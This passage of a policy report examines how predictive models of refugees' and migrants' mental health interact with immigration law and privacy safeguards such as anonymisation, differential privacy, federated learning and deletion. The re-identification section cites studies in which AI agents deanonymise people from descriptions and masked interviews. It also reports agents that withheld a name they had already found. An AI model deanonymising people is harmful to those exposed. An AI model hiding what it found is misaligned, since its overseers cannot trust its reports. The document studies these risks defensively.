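Under federal law, states may not stop government bodies from keeping information about immigration status or exchanging it with other government bodies. The Office of Refugee Resettlement cited the same statute when it dropped its ban on sharing the status of children's sponsors. The statute could make it difficult for California to apply its new rule about immigration status to public hospitals. It should not prevent a state from protecting records held by private hospitals, which are not government bodies, or PTSD scores, which are not information about immigration status. In 2019 a federal appeals court read the statute narrowly and upheld most of California's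 restrictions on helping immigration officers.

State law also loses much of its force once the data have reached the federal government, as the Medicaid transfers showed.

### Mental health and admission to the United States

Under US immigration law, the government can refuse entry or permanent residence to people with a mental disorder if behaviour associated with it poses a threat to them or to others. It can also refuse people whose disorder led to such behaviour in the past if the behaviour is likely to recur. A diagnosis of PTSD is therefore not enough for refusal, but someone with PTSD who recently attacked another person during a flashback may be refused.

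Applicants must see a government-approved doctor, who makes this assessment following instructions from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Because the law also covers threats to the applicant's own safety, a recent suicide attempt can lead to a refusal. This gives applicants a strong reason to hide suicidal thoughts from the doctor.

Refugees chosen for resettlement must pass this medical examination before they travel. Asylum seekers already in the country do not need to pass it to receive asylum, but the health rules apply when they later seek permanent residence. In both cases, the government can waive a refusal on humanitarian grounds, to keep a family together, or in the public interest.

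A model's score should not count here, because the legal test is harmful behaviour and a PTSD model predicts symptoms. It could still have an indirect effect, because a doctor who found "high risk of self-harm" in a patient's file would probably ask more questions and might refer the patient to a specialist. If the score was wrong, the patient would have to convince the doctor that it was.

In guidance issued in November 2025, the State Department told visa officers to consider whether an applicant's medical conditions might lead to expensive, publicly funded care, according to KFF Health News. The listed conditions include heart disease, diabetes, cancer and mental health conditions. Officers are also supposed to consider the health of the applicant's dependants. The legal basis is the "public charge" rule described earlier.

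This guidance applies more broadly than the rule on harmful behaviour, because a visa officer could count depression against someone who has never threatened anybody. Under the guidance, officers also make their own predictions about future costs, though they usually have no medical training. Courts rarely review visa refusals, so an applicant has little chance of getting a wrong prediction corrected.

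Refugees and people granted asylum are exempt from the public charge rule. The guidance mainly affects other migrants, such as a refugee's brother who applies for a family visa. If he has taken antidepressants, his medical history could now count against him. Later the same month, DHS proposed to withdraw most of a 2022 regulation that restricts how officials apply the rule inside the country. The change would give officials more freedom to weigh an applicant's health.

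### Gaps in the protection of predictions

In the EU, people can challenge an incorrect record more easily than an incorrect prediction. If a file wrongly records that a woman attended a trauma clinic, she can have the entry corrected. If it gives her a 70% chance of having PTSD, a psychologist's finding that she is healthy does not prove the figure wrong, because three in ten people with that score would be expected to be healthy. She could, however, demand that the authority add the psychologist's finding or delete the outdated score.

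In 2014, the Court of Justice ruled that migrants were entitled to the personal data in the Dutch government's internal legal analysis of their residence applications, but not to the analysis itself (C-141/12). Later rulings have given people broader rights over assessments of them. A PTSD score also describes a person more directly than a legal analysis does, so it should count as personal data, though an official's reasoning about the score might not.

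The GDPR also protects personal data much better than it controls the model. A simple model with 17 weights doesn't contain anyone's answers, so the reception centre could probably give it to the asylum office without sharing any personal data. The office could then apply it to its own files if it had its own legal basis for doing so, but the asylum seekers might not find out until the AI Act's high-risk rules require the office to inform them.

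In Britain, the immigration exemption is a bigger problem for predictions than for ordinary medical records. Patients usually remember seeing a doctor and can ask the clinic for a copy of the record. If the Home Office has scored someone using old interview answers, that person has no appointment to remember, and the Home Office may be the only body that has the score.

American law protects people least when a government agency makes the prediction itself. HIPAA does not apply to data that a DHS official takes from an asylum interview or from social media, and the Privacy Act does not protect most of the people concerned. The state laws that mention inferred health data cannot bind a federal agency. A psychologist in a California hospital who diagnoses an asylum seeker with PTSD must keep the diagnosis confidential under federal and state law, but an immigration official who gets the same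 result from a model has far fewer legal duties to that person.

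## Technical protection of sensitive attributes

An organisation that predicts migrants' mental health can use technical safeguards to limit what others learn from its data, even where the law does not require it to. How well a safeguard works depends on whom it has to keep out. An outsider sees only what the organisation publishes, such as a table of cases per camp block, an anonymised data set or a trained model. An insider, such as a clerk or a partner agency, can open some of the files. An authority with a lawful order can demand everything the organisation holds, possibly including the keys to encrypted files.

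Most privacy research addresses threats from outsiders, but undocumented migrants usually have more to fear from an authority. Designers of software for aid agencies have accounted for this threat. In *xDup*, Rausch, Chatel and Lueks (2026) present a system that helps agencies find people who have registered twice. They assume that local actors may coerce an agency's field team. They expect the headquarters of a large organisation, which may have legal immunity, to resist such pressure, though hackers could still break into its systems.

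### Removing names

The simplest safeguard is to delete names, phone numbers and registration numbers, but the remaining facts, when combined, can still identify someone. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Improving the management of sensitive data on HDX* gives the example of a 24-year-old widow in a particular camp. The centre, which runs a platform where aid agencies share survey data, says the risk of re-identification in such data can range from 1% to 100%, depending on the facts included.

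If four people in a file share the same age, sex and marital status, someone who knows these facts about one of them has a 25% chance of picking the right record. The more people a file covers, the more of them share any given combination. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) worked out how quickly identification gets harder as the group grows. In one example, a technique that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000 would identify only about 21% in a group of 10,000. A table that is fairly safe for a whole camp can therefore expose people once an agency breaks it down by block.

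The public survey data from Cox's Bazar contain no names, but the file that Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues used must contain a code for each household, because they kept relatives together when they split it. A man who recognised his own answers could use the code to find his wife's, if she also took part, and read what she said about trauma and depression. An outsider would find this much harder because the survey covered less than 1% of the people in the camps, but incomplete coverage is not a reliable defence. According to *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, an attacker can estimate how likely a match is to be correct even if most of the population is missing from the data.

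Mental health apps that record where a phone has been collect especially revealing data. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) estimates that four known points would single out 93% of people in a data set of 60 million.

Some aid agencies replace names with hashes, which are codes that software calculates from the names and other details. As Rausch and colleagues point out, anyone who knows the method can calculate a particular person's code and check whether it is in the file. An attacker can also try every plausible combination of name and birth date until the codes match. Removing or hashing names therefore gives some protection from outsiders, but little from an insider who knows the people in the file or a government that has its own population register.

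### Re-identification from text

Interview transcripts and therapy notes are harder to anonymise than survey answers, partly because software has to find the names first. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test on nursing notes in which a neural network trained on a different collection of medical notes found only 39% of the names, whereas simpler dictionary-based tools found 97%. Software may also miss names transliterated from Rohingya or Dari, so a clinic should test a tool on its own notes before relying on it.

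Removing every identifier from patient notes still leaves clues about the patients. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, used a standard tool to remove identifiers from 222,949 notes about patients at a New York hospital. They then trained a small language model that predicted the patients' sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. It predicted their borough of residence with an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.83 when the identifiers were left in and 0.59 when it used only the diagnosis.

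The researchers next estimated how often an attacker could use these guesses to find the right person in a list of all the patients. The highest rate was 0.34%, or about one patient in 300, which is low but about 37 times the rate from always guessing the most common values. The researchers call access to a complete list a simplifying assumption. Outsiders usually lack such a list, but a government with insurance or registration records may well have one.

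General-purpose language models can also search the web for the person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent descriptions of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, without names or links. The agent identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. Each profile cost $1 to $4. All the users had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than most people.

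Masking names and places does not stop AI agents from identifying people in interviews. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people. They masked the names and places in a sample of interviews that agents had been able to identify, and 85.3% were still identified by at least one agent. Instructing the agents to respect privacy worked better, reducing average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had already found it, and an attacker would not include such an instruction.

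These experiments involved people with public web pages, but many refugees have little online presence. A journalist or activist who fled persecution may have a large one, and is also more likely to have someone looking for them. An official who can search asylum files does not need the web.

Rewriting a text protects people better than masking it. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested both methods on 53 real interviews whose participants an AI agent had identified. After a standard masking tool had processed the interviews, three agents could still identify the participants in 26 to 40 of them. The researchers' own system replaces revealing details with vaguer or different ones. After it had rewritten the interviews, the agents identified the participants in zero to seven of them, and the interviews kept 72% to 76% of the information useful for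 research.

Psychiatric histories are hard to anonymize because the events that identify a patient may also explain the illness. Lim and Kim (2026), in *Anonpsy*, rewrote 90 published case histories, changing patients' ages and circumstances but keeping the order and duration of their symptoms. They report a consistently low risk of re-identification. Such rewriting is useful for research, but a clinic cannot treat a torture survivor from notes that describe a different event. It has to keep the original notes, which an insider may be able to open and an authority may be able to demand.

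### Groups that share a diagnosis

An organisation can also make the data in a file less precise, for example by replacing exact ages with ranges, until every record matches several others. If each record matches at least nine others, nobody can tell which of them belongs to a particular person. This is called k-anonymity.

A file can still reveal a diagnosis when each person in it shares an age range and location with others. Suppose a file contains ten women aged 20 to 29 from the same camp block, and all ten have PTSD. A neighbour who knows that a 24-year-old woman from the block is in the file learns that she has PTSD without finding her record. If nine of the ten had PTSD, the neighbour could be 90% sure. Requiring a mix of diagnoses in each group would help, but if the file came from a trauma clinic, just being in it would reveal a lot about her.

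### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a published result, usually by adding random noise. A parameter called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any given result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.65 when ε is 0.5. A smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection.

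The organisation usually draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. One person can change a count of depressed people by at most one, so the distribution has a scale of 1/ε. When ε is 0.5, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is 2 × √2, or about 2.8.

The survey in Cox's Bazar found 1,089 people with elevated depressive symptoms, and noise of this size would typically change that total by only about 0.3%. In a camp block with four cases, however, the published figure might easily be one or seven. An agency that used such figures to decide where to send counsellors would make mistakes, because a block with four cases would appear to have more than a block with eight about 14% of the time.

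Repeated publication weakens the protection. If an agency publishes a new noisy count every month, the epsilons add up, reaching 6 after a year. If the true count stays at four, anyone can average the twelve figures and reduce the standard deviation of the noise to about 0.8. The agency therefore has to decide in advance how much it will publish in total.

Differential privacy protects people well from outsiders, but in its usual form the agency collecting the data still holds their exact answers, so the method doesn't protect them from an authority that can demand those answers. It also doesn't stop anyone from using the published results to make predictions about people who never took part.

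### Accuracy for small groups

Developers can also train a model with differential privacy, typically by limiting each record's influence on the model and adding noise at every training step. This makes it harder to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which would be sensitive information if the data came from a trauma clinic. According to *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026), people in the smallest groups are the most exposed to attacks that try to find this out.

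Differential privacy can also reduce a model's accuracy most for small groups. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) found that a model for recognising gender was less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and that private training widened the gap. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports an experiment in which private training lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points for well-represented classes but by 68 points for an underrepresented one. The same paper found no consistent disadvantage for the smaller group in two other data sets, including one in which women were underrepresented.

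Recent theory supports the general pattern. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) shows that the error from privacy protection shrinks as a group's share of the data grows. Developers can reduce the problem. For example, *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) limits how far training can reduce a record's influence, which improves results for the worst-affected groups.

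The loss of accuracy also depends on the type of model. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) cites earlier results in which the accuracy of a logistic regression fell from 83.8% to 62.6% with an epsilon of 0.1, while that of a neural network hardly changed. Simple models therefore do not necessarily lose less accuracy when noise is added. None of these experiments used data on refugees. Since the Cox's Bazar data are public, researchers could train the depression model with differential privacy and see for which groups it becomes less accurate.

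### Federated and split learning

Federated learning lets several clinics train a model together without pooling their patients' records. A coordinator sends each clinic a copy of the model. Each clinic trains its copy on its own records and returns only the changed weights. The coordinator averages the weights and sends out the new model, and the process repeats.

In split learning, each clinic runs only the first part of the model, which turns a record into a list of numbers. The clinic sends these numbers to a server, which runs the rest of the model. During training, the server compares the model's prediction with the correct answer and sends back a correction for the clinic's part.

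In *LLM-Based Schema-Aware Split Learning*, Syfullah and Khalil (2026) compared the two methods for predicting mental distress. They used four public surveys of technology workers, students and the general public, which had different questions and answer scales. To combine the surveys, they turned each person's answers into text that a language model could process, such as "Sleep duration: less than 5 hours". They divided up to 2,000 training examples among ten simulated institutions.

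Split learning scored 0.708 on average and federated learning 0.687. The score gives partial credit for answers that resemble the correct one, so it is not the share of people classified correctly. In one survey, the model also seems to have predicted a severity level from the same symptom answers used to calculate it. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would predict depression from facts about food or housing.

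The difference in computing needs is more convincing. Split learning required about 1.3 gigabytes of graphics memory at each institution, compared with 15 to 25 gigabytes for federated learning. A small clinic could therefore take part in split learning with much cheaper equipment.

But the server may be able to recover people's answers. Syfullah and Khalil do not claim that the numbers sent to it are safe from reconstruction. At the start of training, the institution's part of the model does little more than replace each word, or part of a word, with numbers from a publicly available language model, so the server could probably look up these numbers and recover the text. Syfullah and Khalil also write that the correct labels never leave the institution, yet their server compares its predictions with them. If the server receives these labels, they reveal who is depressed, which is the information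 that most needs protection.

Federated learning can leak information too, because the changes in the weights depend on the patients' records. Developers can reduce this risk by adding noise, or by encrypting the changes so that the coordinator sees only their sum. Another advantage of federated learning is that each clinic has a full copy of the trained model and can make predictions on its own. With split learning, the clinic still has to send every new patient's numbers to the server to get a prediction.

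Neither method by itself stops an outsider from learning about the training data from a published model, and neither protects against insiders at the clinic. Their main benefit is that no single organisation holds everyone's records. An authority has to request records from each clinic separately, whereas the US Medicaid agency could send millions at once. Each clinic must still obey a lawful order, and a small charity may find one harder to contest than a large organisation would.

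The system for finding duplicate registrations has a similar strength, because field teams compare their lists in encrypted form and learn only which entries probably match. In a test with artificial data, it missed 0.6% of duplicates. Officials who coerced one team would not automatically get the other teams' lists, but they could make that team submit names one by one to find out who had registered elsewhere. Rausch and colleagues consider this risk unavoidable in any such system and recommend limiting the number of queries.

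### Collecting fewer facts

Data minimisation is a legal duty in Europe, and experiments suggest that models often need much less data than organisations collect. In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) trained a model on data about a bank's customers and removed as many entries as possible. Accuracy fell by 2% with 18.75% of the entries left, and by 5% with 6.25% left.

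The researchers removed individual entries rather than whole questions, so the data might keep one customer's age and another's income. An algorithm can choose which entries to remove only after someone has collected them all, so a refugee would still have to answer every question. Ganesh and colleagues also found that removing data did not reliably make people harder to identify, partly because an attacker can often infer the missing entries from those that remain.

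Removing whole questions from the Cox's Bazar models reduced their accuracy more noticeably. For PTSD, the full model's AUC was 0.802. It fell to 0.769 without self-rated health, 0.767 without past trauma and 0.685 with only the factors that aid programmes could change. An agency could reasonably accept the loss of 0.035 from dropping the trauma questions, since those are probably the most painful to answer and their answers the most dangerous if leaked.

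Some other facts contribute very little. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues estimated how much each fact typically shifts a prediction of depression. Self-rated health scored 0.63 and employment, in tenth place, scored 0.14. The remaining seven scored lower, including whether the dwelling had electricity, which only 4.3% of people had. An agency could probably do without all seven, although the researchers do not report a model with just the top ten.

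Not collecting a fact protects it from outsiders, insiders and authorities alike, unless someone can infer it from other data.

### Deletion and encryption

Encryption makes a file unreadable without a key. It protects patients if a thief steals a laptop, and it can keep out insiders who do not need the file. But the clinic needs to read its own records, so it normally has the key, and a court may be able to order the clinic to decrypt them.

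If only the patient's phone can decrypt the results, the clinic has nothing readable to hand over. A humanitarian agency could instead keep the keys at its headquarters, which may have immunity from court orders, but field staff would then lose access whenever the connection failed. *Janus* (2023) describes a system that uses biometric data to detect duplicate registrations. The system is designed so that anyone who compromises just one of the organisations involved learns nothing about the aid recipients. The paper also warns that immunity does not protect a valuable database from hackers.

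Deletion is more reliable when an authority can compel a clinic to disclose data, because the clinic cannot hand over what it no longer has. A clinic that scores 100 people a month holds 2,400 scores if it keeps them for two years, but about 100 if it deletes each one after 30 days. Deletion has to be routine, because destroying records after an order arrives is usually illegal. A court might also order the clinic to stop deleting scores.

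The clinic also has to delete the backups and any copies it has shared, which ICE found difficult with the Medicaid data. Deleting the scores achieves little if the clinic keeps both the model and the patients' answers, because it could calculate the scores again. The law may require the clinic to keep medical records for years, but the clinic can record the psychologist's findings in them instead of the score.

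Deletion makes it harder to investigate complaints or check later how well the model worked. The clinic can still keep some totals, such as how many people the model flagged and how many of them turned out to be depressed.

### Testing for unequal errors

To protect undocumented patients, a clinic may choose not to record their immigration status. A predictive model can still treat these patients differently because of proxies such as language, address or type of insurance. *NLP Privacy Risk Identification in Social Media (NLP-PRISM)* (2026) notes that software can infer people's native language from their writing, and that native language often correlates with nationality, ethnicity or migration status. According to *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), language models can also infer ethnicity from names in the United States at least about as accurately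 as the standard method, which relies on census data.

Without a record of immigration status, the clinic also can't easily check whether the model works equally well for undocumented patients. Suppose it screens 1,000 people, 200 of whom are undocumented, and a quarter of each group is depressed. The model finds 75% of the depressed patients with legal status but only 50% of those without. The clinic would see only the overall sensitivity of 70%, which looks fine, and wouldn't notice the gap.

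The clinic could use a proxy to guess who is undocumented and compare the model's errors in the two groups. If the proxy is right for 80% of the people in each group, half of those it labels as undocumented have legal status. The gap in sensitivity would then appear to be 11 percentage points instead of 25. The clinic could correct for this if it knew how often the proxy was wrong, but finding that out requires knowing some people's real status. The guesses would also form a list that immigration officers might want.

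Another option is to add noise to each patient's answer before the clinic sees it, which is a form of local differential privacy. Patients toss a coin in private. If it lands heads, they say truthfully whether they are undocumented. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. No single answer proves a patient's status, but the clinic can still estimate the share of patients who are undocumented because it knows the odds of the coin tosses.

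In the example, the corrected gap would be 25 points on average, but its standard error would be about 18 points, compared with 8 if the clinic knew everyone's status. The clinic would need about five times as many patients to estimate the gap as precisely. The answers could also harm patients. Of those who answered "yes", 43% would be undocumented, compared with 20% of all patients, and immigration officers might consider that enough reason to visit them.

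The clinic and a legal aid charity could also do the test together. The charity often already knows its clients' immigration status, and the clinic has the predictions and the psychologists' findings. Using cryptographic methods related to those in the duplicate-registration system, they could calculate the model's sensitivity for each group without showing each other their records. An authority would then have to compel both organisations to find out who was undocumented and depressed, but it could still obtain a list of undocumented clients with an order to the charity alone.

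For most clinics, the best choice is probably to test the model once on volunteers. An outside researcher would ask them about their immigration status, record the answers without names beside the model's predictions and the psychologist's findings, calculate the error rates and destroy the sheet the same day. The most frightened patients would probably not volunteer, so the test could miss the people for whom the model works worst. But the sensitive list would exist for only a few hours, and the clinic would never have it.
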